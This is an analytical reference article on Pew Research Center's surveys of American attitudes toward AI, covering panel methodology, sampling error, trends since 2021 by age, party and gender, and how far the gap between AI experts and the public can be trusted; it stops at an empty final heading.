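# Pew Research Center's surveys of American attitudes toward artificial intelligence

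## Who runs Pew's AI surveys, and how do they ask the questions?

Pew Research Center is a polling and research organisation in Washington, D.C. It has surveyed American adults about artificial intelligence (AI) every year since 2021, and its best-known finding is that about half of them feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2025 it also published a comparison of the public's views with those of 1,013 AI experts. The conclusions we can draw from either result depend on whom Pew reaches and exactly what it asks.

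Pew is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, a Philadelphia charity that is also its main funder. It calls itself a "nonpartisan, nonadvocacy fact tank" and takes no policy positions, as it states at the front of reports such as *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). This rule limits what Pew can conclude, but Pew still chooses its topics and wording, and those choices also shape the results.

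Two Pew teams run the AI surveys. Eileen Yam directs the science and society team, where Brian Kennedy is a senior researcher and Emma Kikuchi is a research analyst. Giancarlo Pasquini worked with them on AI in healthcare; *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) lists him as a former research associate. Monica Anderson directs the internet and technology team, which includes Jeffrey Gottfried, Colleen McClain, Michelle Faverio and Eugenie Park. Some surveys, such as those from November 2021 and August 2024, include questions from both teams.

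Alec Tyson helped write the first report in the series, *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), by Rainie, Funk and colleagues. By August 2023 he was an associate director of research. When that summer's results showed a 14-point rise in concern over eight months, he called it "a notable shift in public opinion" in TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*. The August 2026 report by Kikuchi and colleagues does not list him among its researchers.

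### One survey from start to finish

All respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults whom Pew recruits at random from residential addresses and surveys regularly. The survey of August 12–18, 2024 is a useful example because Pew later compared its results with experts' answers. Pew describes the procedure in the methodology of *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

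About once a year, Pew recruits survey participants by mail. It draws a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's delivery file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and sends each household an invitation with a payment in advance. Pew asks for the adult with the next birthday to reply, so that the household doesn't just choose the person who most enjoys surveys. Before 2018, Pew recruited by dialling random telephone numbers.

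For the August 2024 survey, Pew selected 5,961 panel members. It included every Hispanic man, non-Hispanic Black man and non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel to get more precise figures for these smaller groups, and sampled everyone else at rates meant to keep each group close to its share of the population. SSRS, the survey firm that did the fieldwork, sent invitations by email and text message with up to two reminders, and made up to six calls to members who prefer the telephone. 5,195 people answered online and 215 by phone, in English or Spanish. Pew offered each of them between $5 and $15, depending on how hard their group is to reach.

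To catch careless respondents, Pew's researchers then looked for people who had left very many questions blank or had always chosen the first or last answer listed, and they removed five.

The last step is weighting, or counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches known features of the population. For example, if graduates made up 45% of respondents but only 35% of adults, each graduate would count as about 0.78 of a person. Pew starts with each member's chance of having joined the panel, then adjusts the weights to match official figures on age, gender, education, race and region. It also adjusts for party affiliation, religion, internet use and volunteering. Finally, it trims the most extreme weights, at about the 1st and 99th percentiles, because very uneven weights make the results less precise.

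The margin of sampling error for the whole sample was 1.6 percentage points. At 95% confidence, this is how far a result could differ from the whole population's answer because of who happened to be sampled. A simple random sample of 5,410 people would have a margin of about 1.3 points, and the sample design and weighting account for the difference. Their effect varies between surveys. In November 2021 Pew interviewed 10,260 people, nearly twice as many, and the margin was still 1.6 points. Margins are wider for smaller groups (3.3 points for the 1,302 city dwellers in August 2024) and for comparisons between years. A change of less than about 2.4 points between August 2024 and June 2026 could be chance alone.

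### How 91% becomes 3%

In August 2024, 91% of the panel members Pew sampled answered the survey, but the cumulative response rate, the share of everyone originally invited to the panel who ended up answering this survey, was 3%. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2024) gives the steps between the two figures. Of every 1,000 people invited to a recruitment survey, about 110 respond, and about 80 of those agree to join the panel. By August 2024, 40% of the people who had ever joined were still active, which leaves 32, and 91% of those is 29. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports almost the same rates for the June 2026 survey, with 86% responding at the last step and a cumulative response rate of 3% again.

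Nearly all the loss, then, comes before anyone sees a question about AI, so it is not caused by boredom with the subject or fear of it. But people who answer a pollster's letter, agree to take surveys regularly and keep taking them may be unusual in other ways. If those differences are related to opinions about AI and weighting does not correct for them, the results will be off. This error is called nonresponse bias. A larger sample does not fix it, and the margin of sampling error does not include it.

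To guard against an unrepresentative panel, Pew weights its samples on characteristics that include volunteering and frequency of internet use. Weighting on volunteering helps if panel members are more public-spirited than other Americans. By June 2025 Pew had added presidential vote. In the June 2026 survey it checked members' reports of having voted in 2024 against a national voter registry, then weighted the sample to match turnout and the official result.

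Weighting works as far as the listed traits account for the difference between people who join the panel and people who don't. No census records how people feel about AI, so nobody can check those answers against one. The panel could include too many keen users of technology. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health purposes, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned, so such a panel would understate concern. Weighting on internet use should remove some of that bias, though how much is hard to say. Any bias that stays the same from year to year would distort the level of concern more than the change in it.

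### The concern-excitement question

Pew's headline figure comes from a question asking whether, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In the August 2024 questionnaire, which Pew Research Center (2025) published with the expert comparison, Pew randomizes the order of the first two answers for each respondent, so any tendency to pick the first answer cancels out between them. The "equally concerned and excited" answer always comes last, so randomization doesn't offset any effect of that position.

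The concern-excitement question has no "not sure" option. Telephone interviewers can record a "don't know", but they do not read it out, and people online can only leave the question blank. Pew does offer "not sure" elsewhere in the same questionnaire, and 33% chose it when asked whether AI was more likely to harm or to benefit them personally, according to the topline from Pew Research Center (2025), which gives the exact wording and the percentage for every answer. On the concern-excitement question, 1% gave no answer and 38% chose the middle option. Some of that 38% must surely have no settled view, but they are counted together with people who feel strongly both ways and people who feel little either way.

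This question measures the balance of people's feelings about AI. It counts mild doubts the same as terror, and fear of losing a job the same as fear that machines will outwit humanity. It also combines uses of AI that people judge very differently. The topline from the November 2021 survey (Pew Research Center, 2022) shows that 52% would be very concerned about AI programs that make important life decisions for people, compared with 7% for programs that do household chores. The question does not measure support for any law or policy. Pew asks about regulation separately, and a person can be more concerned than excited and still not want the government to intervene.

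### What has changed since 2021

Pew prints the results from 2021 onwards as one series. The conditions behind them have not been uniform.

| Survey | Respondents | Interviews | What came just before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | Online | For half the sample, a question on technology's effect on society; for the other half, on science's effect |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | Online | A definition of AI and a question on how much people had heard about it |
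| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | Online | The same |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | Online and telephone | The same |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | Online and telephone | The same |
| June 2026 | 3,488 | Online and telephone | Nothing: Pew lists it as the first question |

Pew's 2021 wording differs from the rest of the series. That year's question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and defined them as programs that learn tasks humans typically do, for instance recognising speech or pictures. In December 2022, as the topline from Pew Research Center (2023) shows, Pew dropped "computer programs" and moved the definition into the preceding question, which asked about awareness. Pew notes the difference in a footnote whenever it prints the series. The lead-in also differed. In 2021, half the sample was first asked about science's effect on society and the other half about technology's. The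 effect was called mostly positive by 65% of those asked about science and 48% of those asked about technology, so the two halves may have reached the AI question in slightly different moods.

From October 2016 to June 2024, Pew ran the panel entirely online and gave tablets and data plans to adults without internet at home. The August 2024 survey was the first in this series to include phone interviews, but they made up only 4% of the total. Even if phone respondents had differed from online ones by 20 points, the overall figure would have moved by less than a point before weighting. Around the same time, SSRS took over the fieldwork from Ipsos, the survey firm Pew had worked with in 2022 and 2023. Pew also switched from inviting all active panel members, as it had in 2023, to inviting a sample of them.

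The 2026 change has received less attention but may matter more. In February, Pew removed the definition of AI from the awareness question. In June, it asked the concern-excitement question first, with no definition or awareness question before it (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew normally marks where it has held back earlier questions for later release, as it did in another questionnaire from the same survey (Pew Research Center, 2026), but this questionnaire has no such mark. Respondents from 2022 to 2025 had just read a fairly mild description of AI, with speech and picture recognition as the examples, whereas those in June 2026 had only their own idea of it. The share more concerned than excited rose from 50% to 52% between the last two surveys, a change too small to distinguish from sampling error, let alone attribute to the missing definition.

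None of these alterations can account for the one large change in the series, the 14-point rise in concern that Tyson remarked on. Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the rise occurred, Pew did not change the wording, the definition, the awareness question or the online format. The one known difference is that the December 2022 survey also asked people about their attitude to taking risks, apparently before the AI questions. This is unlikely to have lowered concern by anything close to 14 points.

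### What people have in mind when they say "AI"

The meaning of "AI" can change even when the wording of a survey question stays the same. In February 2026, Pew for the first time asked people to name, in a few words of their own, the first type of AI that comes to mind. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *What do Americans think AI is?* that about three in ten named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot. Another 8% mentioned robots and science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Smaller shares named images and videos (7%), generative AI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots (6%), and search engines (3%). Another 4% gave a negative opinion instead of naming a technology.

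In November 2021, hardly anyone could have meant quite the same thing by the most common of those answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about two weeks before Pew's second survey. In that survey, Pew also tested whether people could recognise AI in everyday life. The correct answers included playlist recommendations, spam filters, fitness trackers, security cameras that spot a stranger at the door, and a customer-service chatbot. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told TechNewsWorld in 2023 that people whom Pew surveyed in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies".

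Castro is very probably right, but the size of the effect is unknown because Pew has no answers from 2021 to compare with those from 2026. The rise in concern since then, from 37% to about half, includes both people who came to think worse of the same technology and people who were reacting to a new one with the same name. This matters little to readers who want to know how Americans feel about AI as they now encounter it, but it matters a good deal more to anyone who cites the trend as proof that people fear AI more as they become familiar with it, since they have largely become familiar with a product that did not exist when the series began.

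## What have Americans said since 2021, and which groups have changed their minds?

Nearly all of the rise in concern about AI came between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in November 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently, and 38% in December 2022. By the first week of August 2023 it was 52%, and it has moved by no more than two points since then. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the topline for the latest survey, gives the full series.

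| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

During the jump, the share giving the middle answer fell 10 points and the share "more excited than concerned" fell 5, so the rise in concern was matched mainly by a drop in mixed feelings. Enthusiasm was never common and has halved since 2021. These are net changes, and some people will have moved the other way.

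### Had people simply heard more about AI?

ChatGPT came out just before the December 2022 survey, and AI was in the news constantly in the months that followed. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33%. Concern rose from 31% to 47% within that group and by 19 points, to 58%, among people who had heard only a little, so wider awareness alone doesn't seem to explain the increase.

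Given those figures, greater awareness is a poor explanation for the rise in concern. In December 2022, 31% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little, so moving people from "a little" to "a lot" should have lowered concern slightly. Newcomers to the "a lot" group can't account for its increase in concern either. Even if all of them had been more concerned than excited, concern in the group would have reached only about 46% if everyone already in it had kept the same view. People who had already heard a lot about AI must have become more worried.

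What Americans heard about AI probably affected their opinions more than how much they heard, though Pew's awareness question does not ask whether the news was good or bad. Personal experience can have played only a limited part, because opinions shifted before most people had tried ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of adults had ever used it as of 2023.

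### Which changes are bigger than chance?

Since 2023 the headline figure has gone from 52% to 51%, 50% and back to 52%, and news reports tend to find a story in each step. The margins of sampling error show whether there is one. In August 2024 the margin was 1.6 points, and in June 2026 it was 1.8. To get the margin for the difference between two surveys, we square each margin, add the squares and take the square root:

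√(1.6² + 1.8²) = √5.8 ≈ 2.4 points

The rise from 51% to 52% is well within that range. In the same two surveys, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%. This seven-point rise is almost three times the margin.

The calculation treats the two samples as independent, but they may overlap because Pew drew both from the same panel. People who answer twice tend to give similar answers, so the true margin for the change is probably a little smaller than 2.4 points. The drop in excitement from 11% to 9% is harder to judge. It exceeds the margin for the difference, which is only about 1.4 points because margins shrink for percentages far from 50%. But Pew rounds its figures, so the unrounded drop could be anywhere from just over one point to just under three, which is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

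The seven-point rise in the share expecting fewer jobs came from people who had expected little difference (down from 14% to 10%) and people who had been unsure (16% to 14%). Only 5% expected more jobs in either year. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) blames alarming headlines, arguing that research finds far fewer AI job losses than people suppose. Headlines may well have had an effect, but few losses so far do not refute a forecast for the next two decades, and Pew's question does not cover people's reasons for their expectations.

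### Young adults

The steady total since 2023 conceals a good deal of movement. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share more concerned than excited in each age group:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
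| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Among people over 30, nearly all the increase in concern had happened by 2023. Concern kept rising among adults under 30, and in 2026 a majority of them were more concerned than excited for the first time. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell 12 points from its peak, which McClain and Park don't mention in their summary. These two changes roughly cancel out in the overall figure.

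An age group that made up a fifth of the respondents would have a margin of error of about 4 points in 2026, and a change from the year before would need to exceed about 5 points to be distinguishable from chance. The rise among under-30s from 47% to 55% is larger than that, and so is the fall over a longer period among those aged 50 to 64.

The membership of the under-30 group also changes as people age. Adults aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were children in 2021, and those who were 25 to 29 in 2021 have since left the group. Part of the 24-point rise since 2021 could therefore come from worried teenagers reaching adulthood. But only about one in twelve members of the group is replaced each year, so most of the latest 8-point rise must come from young adults who changed their minds.

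Job prospects are one plausible reason. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, a bigger increase than in any other age group. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues found that many under-30s also thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively (61%) and at forming meaningful relationships (58%), compared with about four in ten adults over 65. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) that young adults have also become more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI will improve patients' health.

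In Pew Research Center's surveys on AI, older adults are usually more concerned than younger ones. This was true in 18 of the 25 countries covered by its 2025 report, *How People Around the World View AI*.

### Do people who use chatbots worry less?

Young Americans are also the most likely to use chatbots. Among all adults, use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though the question changed. In 2024 Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, and in 2026 it reported whether people "ever use" them. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once and gave up should say yes to the first question but might say no to the second, so the new wording more likely understates the growth than exaggerates it.

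News reports have sometimes misread Pew's figures on what people use chatbots for. Guskin and Schreier's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (ABC News, 2026) gave 42% as the share of chatbot users who use them to search for information. Pew's 42% is the share of all adults who do so, equivalent to about 86% of chatbot users.

The age breakdown comes from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The last three columns show how people expect AI to affect society over the next 20 years.

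| Age | Used chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use them daily | Negative | Positive | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 39% | 17% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 35% | 15% | 21% |

Under-30s are the most negative group on the impact question, while over-65s are still slightly more negative than under-30s on the concern-excitement question. Part of the difference arises because only the impact question offers a "not sure" option, which a fifth of over-65s chose. The gap between under-30s and the other groups narrows but remains if we count only people who expected a mainly good or mainly bad impact, with 77% of under-30s negative compared with about 70% of each other group.

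Adults aged 18 to 29 and 30 to 49 use chatbots about equally, but the older group is no more pessimistic about AI than people in their fifties, so these figures don't show that using chatbots turns people against AI. Among under-30s, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect a negative impact, so at least 14% do both. The overlap may not be much larger, because some of those who expect a negative impact may be among the third who don't use chatbots.

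The figures on gender also give little support to the idea that familiarity with AI makes people either more comfortable or more alarmed. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot. By 2026 the figures were 50% and 47%, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), although men were still more likely to use one daily (27% to 20%). Women remained much more doubtful about AI. Among women, 17% expected it to affect them personally for the better and 33% for the worse, compared with 29% and 27% of men. And 68% of women thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 58% of men.

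Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI*, found that 70% of Asian adults used chatbots, compared with 49% of Hispanic and Black adults and 46% of White adults. Asian adults were also the only group to lean toward expecting AI to be good for them personally, by 41% to 20%. The pattern held when Pew took gender, age, income and education into account. The findings apply only to Asian adults who speak English, and others may well see AI differently.

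In August 2023, 46% of college graduates thought AI did more to help than to hurt doctors in giving good care, compared with 32% of other adults. Graduates were more favourable about most of the uses Pew listed, but they were more critical on privacy, where 59% of them thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 50% of adults without a degree.

### Republicans and Democrats

In the first years of the series, Republicans were more worried than Democrats, by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, according to the technology newsletter Tech Brew (2025). The gap had closed by June 2025. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, including independents who lean toward each party, were more concerned than excited that month.

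Concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and then to 51%. Among Republicans, it fell 9 points after 2023, from about 59% to about 50%. It is unclear whether the parties still have similar levels of concern, because McClain and Park break down the June 2026 result by age but not by party.

The change of president might explain some of this, since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with a policy of promoting AI, which may have reassured Republicans. But most of the Democrats' increase came between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so opposition to the White House can't have caused that part.

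The case is much stronger for trust in regulation. Gottfried and colleagues asked in February 2026 how confident people were that the government would regulate AI effectively and that companies would develop and use it responsibly. These are the shares with little or no confidence:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
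| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Democrats and Republicans switched positions on government. Guskin and Schreier suggested that this may be because a Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026. Trust in government more generally has also been consistently higher in the party that holds the White House since the 1970s, according to Bell's *Public Trust in Government* (2025). Between May 2024 and September 2025, the share who trust the government in Washington to do what is right at least most of the time fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. The polling firm Gallup also found large partisan swings between 2024 and 2025, but little change among independents.

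The change may have little to do with AI regulation itself. Democrats' confidence in the government on AI fell by 20 points, and their general trust in government fell by 26. Among Republicans, the same measures rose by 9 and 15 points. The questions differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the pattern is close to what we would see if partisans answered the AI question based on their view of the administration.

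The other possibility is that people judged what the government did. The new administration has favoured deregulation and reversed earlier federal oversight measures (The Washington Times, 2026), and that alone could reasonably have made a Democrat who wants strict rules lose confidence. This explains the change among Republicans less well. In October 2026, 61% of them wanted more regulation of AI, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. If Republicans were judging the government by how much it regulates, deregulation should have made them less confident, but they became more confident. Some may, however, think that light rules are effective.

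Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that in March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration, 44% of Americans trusted the US to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. For the EU, 43% did and 40% did not, and for China, 13% did and 76% did not. Republicans trusted the US more than Democrats did (54% to 36%), while Democrats trusted the EU more than Republicans did (54% to 33%). Majorities of both parties distrusted China. Democrats, then, had not given up on regulation itself. The results fit both readings, since Democrats may have preferred the EU because Trump does not run it or because its rules are stricter.

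That question is not comparable with the ones about confidence because it asked about trust in "the U.S." rather than confidence in the US government. Combining the results in one series would make distrust appear to fall from 62% to 47% and then rise to 67% within a year.

The split over companies is harder to explain by who is president, since the president doesn't run them. The Washington Times reported that the Axios Harris poll, which ranks companies' reputations, found a similar gap opening after 2024. Pew did not ask for reasons, but Democrats may associate AI companies with an administration they dislike, or they may trust companies less when the government supervises them less. The change doesn't show in the total, which was 59% in both years.

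Pew's two surveys span only one change of president, so their figures can't show whether opinions shifted because of party loyalty or in reaction to policy. Pew could help distinguish the two by comparing the answers of panel members who took part both times, or by separately reporting the answers of independents who lean to neither party. Surveys after another change of president would be a better test. Loyalty doesn't explain the level of doubt, though, because 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's regulation of AI under Biden, and 61% of Republicans lacked it under Trump.

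## How did Pew compare the public with AI experts, and how far can the gap be trusted?

In the autumn of 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who work on AI or study it, asking many of the questions it had asked the public that August. The experts were far more hopeful, with 56% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But Pew could not select experts the way it selects its survey panel, so the gap needs more checking than the results for the public do.

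### How Pew found its experts

Pew recruits its panel from a list of nearly all US home addresses. No such list of AI experts exists, so Pew's researchers built one from 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024, all named in Pew's methodology. The conferences range from NeurIPS, a very large machine-learning conference, and FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, to trade events such as the AI Summit New York and meetings on AI in government, finance and healthcare. The researchers also included NeurIPS affinity groups such as Black in AI and Women in ML. Brian Kennedy explains in Pew's *Q&A* on the project that they worried about missing groups who are scarce in the field.

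Three outside advisers commented on the sample design, the questionnaire and a draft of the report. They were Shreya Singh Hernández of the Aspen Institute, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution and Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a research institute.

The researchers collected the names of everyone who had presented or published at these conferences and removed people who lived abroad. That left 8,377 people. The researchers found email addresses for 7,933 of them and included them all in the sample for an online survey in English.

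Pew first invited 600 experts in mid-August, but very few responded, so it paused until universities were back in session and rewrote the invitation. In September it ran an experiment on 400 people, offering a random half of them a $25 gift card and the other half nothing. Based on the results, Pew included the gift card in the full survey, which began on October 3. By October 31, after three reminders, it had 1,013 completed questionnaires. Another 29 people had dropped out at the start because they did not confirm that they lived in the US and that their work related to AI.

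Moderators then interviewed 30 of the respondents by video for about half an hour each. Pew chose roughly equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts, and of men and women, so this group was deliberately unlike the survey sample. Only about 20 survey respondents were Black, for example, and seven of them gave interviews. The interviews help explain what experts think but can't be used to estimate how common each view is among them.

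### Where experts and the public differ

These are some of the widest gaps in Pew Research Center's full report, along with a few others. The public figures come from the August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
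| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make humans more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will be good for the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% |
| They will one day trust AI to make important decisions for them | 51% | 13% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
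| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

Pew asked only about half of each group the questions about truck drivers, the economy, medical care and how people do their jobs. Each of these questions went to either 484 or 529 experts, giving a margin of sampling error of up to about 4.5 points, far smaller than any of these gaps between experts and the public.

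Uncertainty among the public accounts for little of the difference. When asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, 33% of the public and 9% of experts answered "not sure". Counting only people who expected either benefit or harm narrows the gap from 52 points to 48, with 84% of experts and 36% of the public expecting to benefit.

Experts were less hopeful than the public about some jobs. They were almost twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, and they were also more pessimistic about lawyers (38% to 23%). They were probably more pessimistic about truck drivers because they think more highly of the technology. Among experts, 51% said that today's AI would do better than a professional at driving someone from place to place, compared with 19% of the public. One expert predicted in an interview that truck drivers would "be gone in 10, 20 years probably". Part of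 the gap may therefore come from different views of how capable AI is. But the public was more likely than the experts to think that AI will learn to "think on its own" (40% to 25%), so the experts don't expect more of AI in every respect.

Experience with AI could also explain some of the gap. Nearly all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public, and 61% of expert users had found chatbots extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of users among the public. Experts also thought AI was more common in daily life, with 79% saying that Americans interact with it at least several times a day, while 27% of Americans said they do. Eileen Yam suggested in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that this might help explain why experts are so much more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on productivity.

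The two groups may also have understood some questions differently. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, guessed that "major harm" makes experts think of catastrophe and other people think of lost jobs or weaker relationships, and Yam agreed that this could explain some of the difference. The public also read Pew's short definition of AI just before the concern-excitement question, while the experts' topline has no such definition.

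### Where they agree

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Are highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
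| Expect AI to be good for elections | 11% | 9% |
| Expect AI to be good for the news people get | 18% | 10% |

The similarity between experts and the public on control is a bit misleading. Similar shares wanted more control only because 26% of the public was unsure, compared with 4% of experts. Experts were twice as likely to be comfortable with the control they had (38% to 19%). Among people who chose a side, 60% of experts and 74% of the public wanted more control.

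The agreement on regulation is more solid, though experts were somewhat more likely than the public to fear that the government would go too far (28% to 21%). Pew's topline shows that 16% of experts and 21% of the public were unsure, but the text of its report mistakenly swaps the two figures. In an interview, an expert at a nonprofit worried about both too much and too little regulation, asking for "limited regulations so that we can innovate" but calling the absence of guardrails "wild".

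### Where the experts differ among themselves

Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the US. Men were more positive in the public survey too, but the gap was much smaller (22% to 12%). Female experts were less likely than male experts to be excited about AI (30% to 53%) and more likely to want more control over it (67% to 54%). Even so, they were three times as likely to expect a positive effect as women in the public survey, and more likely to than men in that survey.

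Experts at universities and those at private companies differed most in their trust in companies. At universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, close to the public's 59%, compared with 39% at private companies. The overall expert figure of 55% therefore depends on the mix of respondents, about two thirds of whom worked at universities and a fifth at companies. Equal numbers from each would have lowered it to about 50%.

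### How much can the missing experts matter?

Pew reports a 12% response rate for the expert survey. It divided the 1,013 completed questionnaires by everyone on its list except 29 ineligible people, so the total includes 444 people whose email addresses it never found. Without them, the rate is about 13%. Yam told 80,000 Hours that Pew "invited 1,000" experts, but that is roughly the number who answered, so a listener could easily conclude that nearly everyone replied.

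Low response rates are normal in this kind of research. The *Expert Survey* (2025) on priorities for AI reliability and security got answers from 53 of 515 researchers, and it reports a 15% response rate for a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Pew's public survey has a cumulative response rate of 3%, but Pew knows the make-up of the adult population and can weight the public's answers to match it. Nobody has a census of AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted. Kennedy says in the Q&A that the respondents do not represent all AI experts.

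The stated margin of error of 3.1 points does not cover nonresponse bias. It is the margin for a simple random sample of 1,013 people, but Pew tried to reach everyone on its list, and the experts chose whether to reply. The margin would be right if those who replied were like a random selection from the list, but we don't know whether they were.

That bias would have to be very large to erase the gap. For the figure across Pew's whole list to match the public's 17%, only about 12% of the experts who didn't answer could expect a positive effect. They would have to be gloomier than the public and very different from the colleagues who did answer, which is hard to believe. A milder bias is plausible. If 40% of the experts who didn't answer expected a positive effect, the figure for the whole list would be about 42%. So the 56% could be much too high, but a large gap would remain.

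### Would a different mix of people close the gap?

The gender figures provide a similar check. If 63% of men and 36% of women were positive and the total was 56%, we can find the share of men, *m*, among the respondents:

63*m* + 36(1 − *m*) = 56, so *m* = 20/27 ≈ 0.74

According to Pew's appendix on the sample, 74% of the expert respondents were men and 21% were women. If the sample had been evenly split between men and women, about 50% would have expected a positive effect. In a sample made up entirely of women, the share would still have been 36%, more than twice the public's 17%. An even split would not necessarily be more accurate, since most people in the field are men.

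The experts differed from the public in other ways. Half were Asian, 32% were White, 5% Hispanic and 2% Black. Four in ten were students, four in ten were under 30, and 86% had a postgraduate degree. Some of these traits are associated with optimism about AI whether or not a person works on it. In the public survey, 31% of Asian adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, about twice the share of White adults.

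If the public had the experts' mix of racial and ethnic groups, its 17% would rise to about 24%, and if it had their mix of men and women, to about 20%. Both are far below the experts' 56%. Education might account for more of the gap, but Pew's report does not break down the public's answers by education, so we can't separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of many years at university. Comparing the experts with postgraduates in the public survey would be fairer than comparing them with all adults.

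### What are these people experts in?

Pew Research Center defines AI experts as people whose work or research shows expertise in AI or related fields, including specialists in ethics, business and social effects. However, NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, publishes far more papers than FAccT, which focuses on fairness and accountability, so technical researchers were probably in the majority. Pew does not report results by field. Someone who designs neural networks has no special knowledge of employment or elections. Their forecast that AI will drive trucks deserves some weight, but economists better understand the costs, laws and demand for freight that will also affect the number of truck drivers.

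Expertise matters even less on the questions about people's own lives. Experts who say AI will benefit them personally may well be right, since many of them make a living from it, but that doesn't mean a cashier who expects harm is wrong.

Earning a living from AI may also affect experts' other answers. Wiblin suggested that people who thought AI would do harm might not go into the field, and Yam added that they might not have stayed. In Pew's survey, 55% of university experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US, compared with 63% of those in companies. With only about 210 company employees in the sample, that difference could be due to chance. The similar results suggest that a stake in AI companies isn't the main source of optimism, but this is only a partial test, because university researchers also have careers and grants that depend on AI, and anyone who left the field because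 they feared AI is missing from both groups. We therefore can't tell from the survey how much of experts' optimism comes from knowledge and how much from the kind of person who chooses this work.

### Do other surveys find the same gap?

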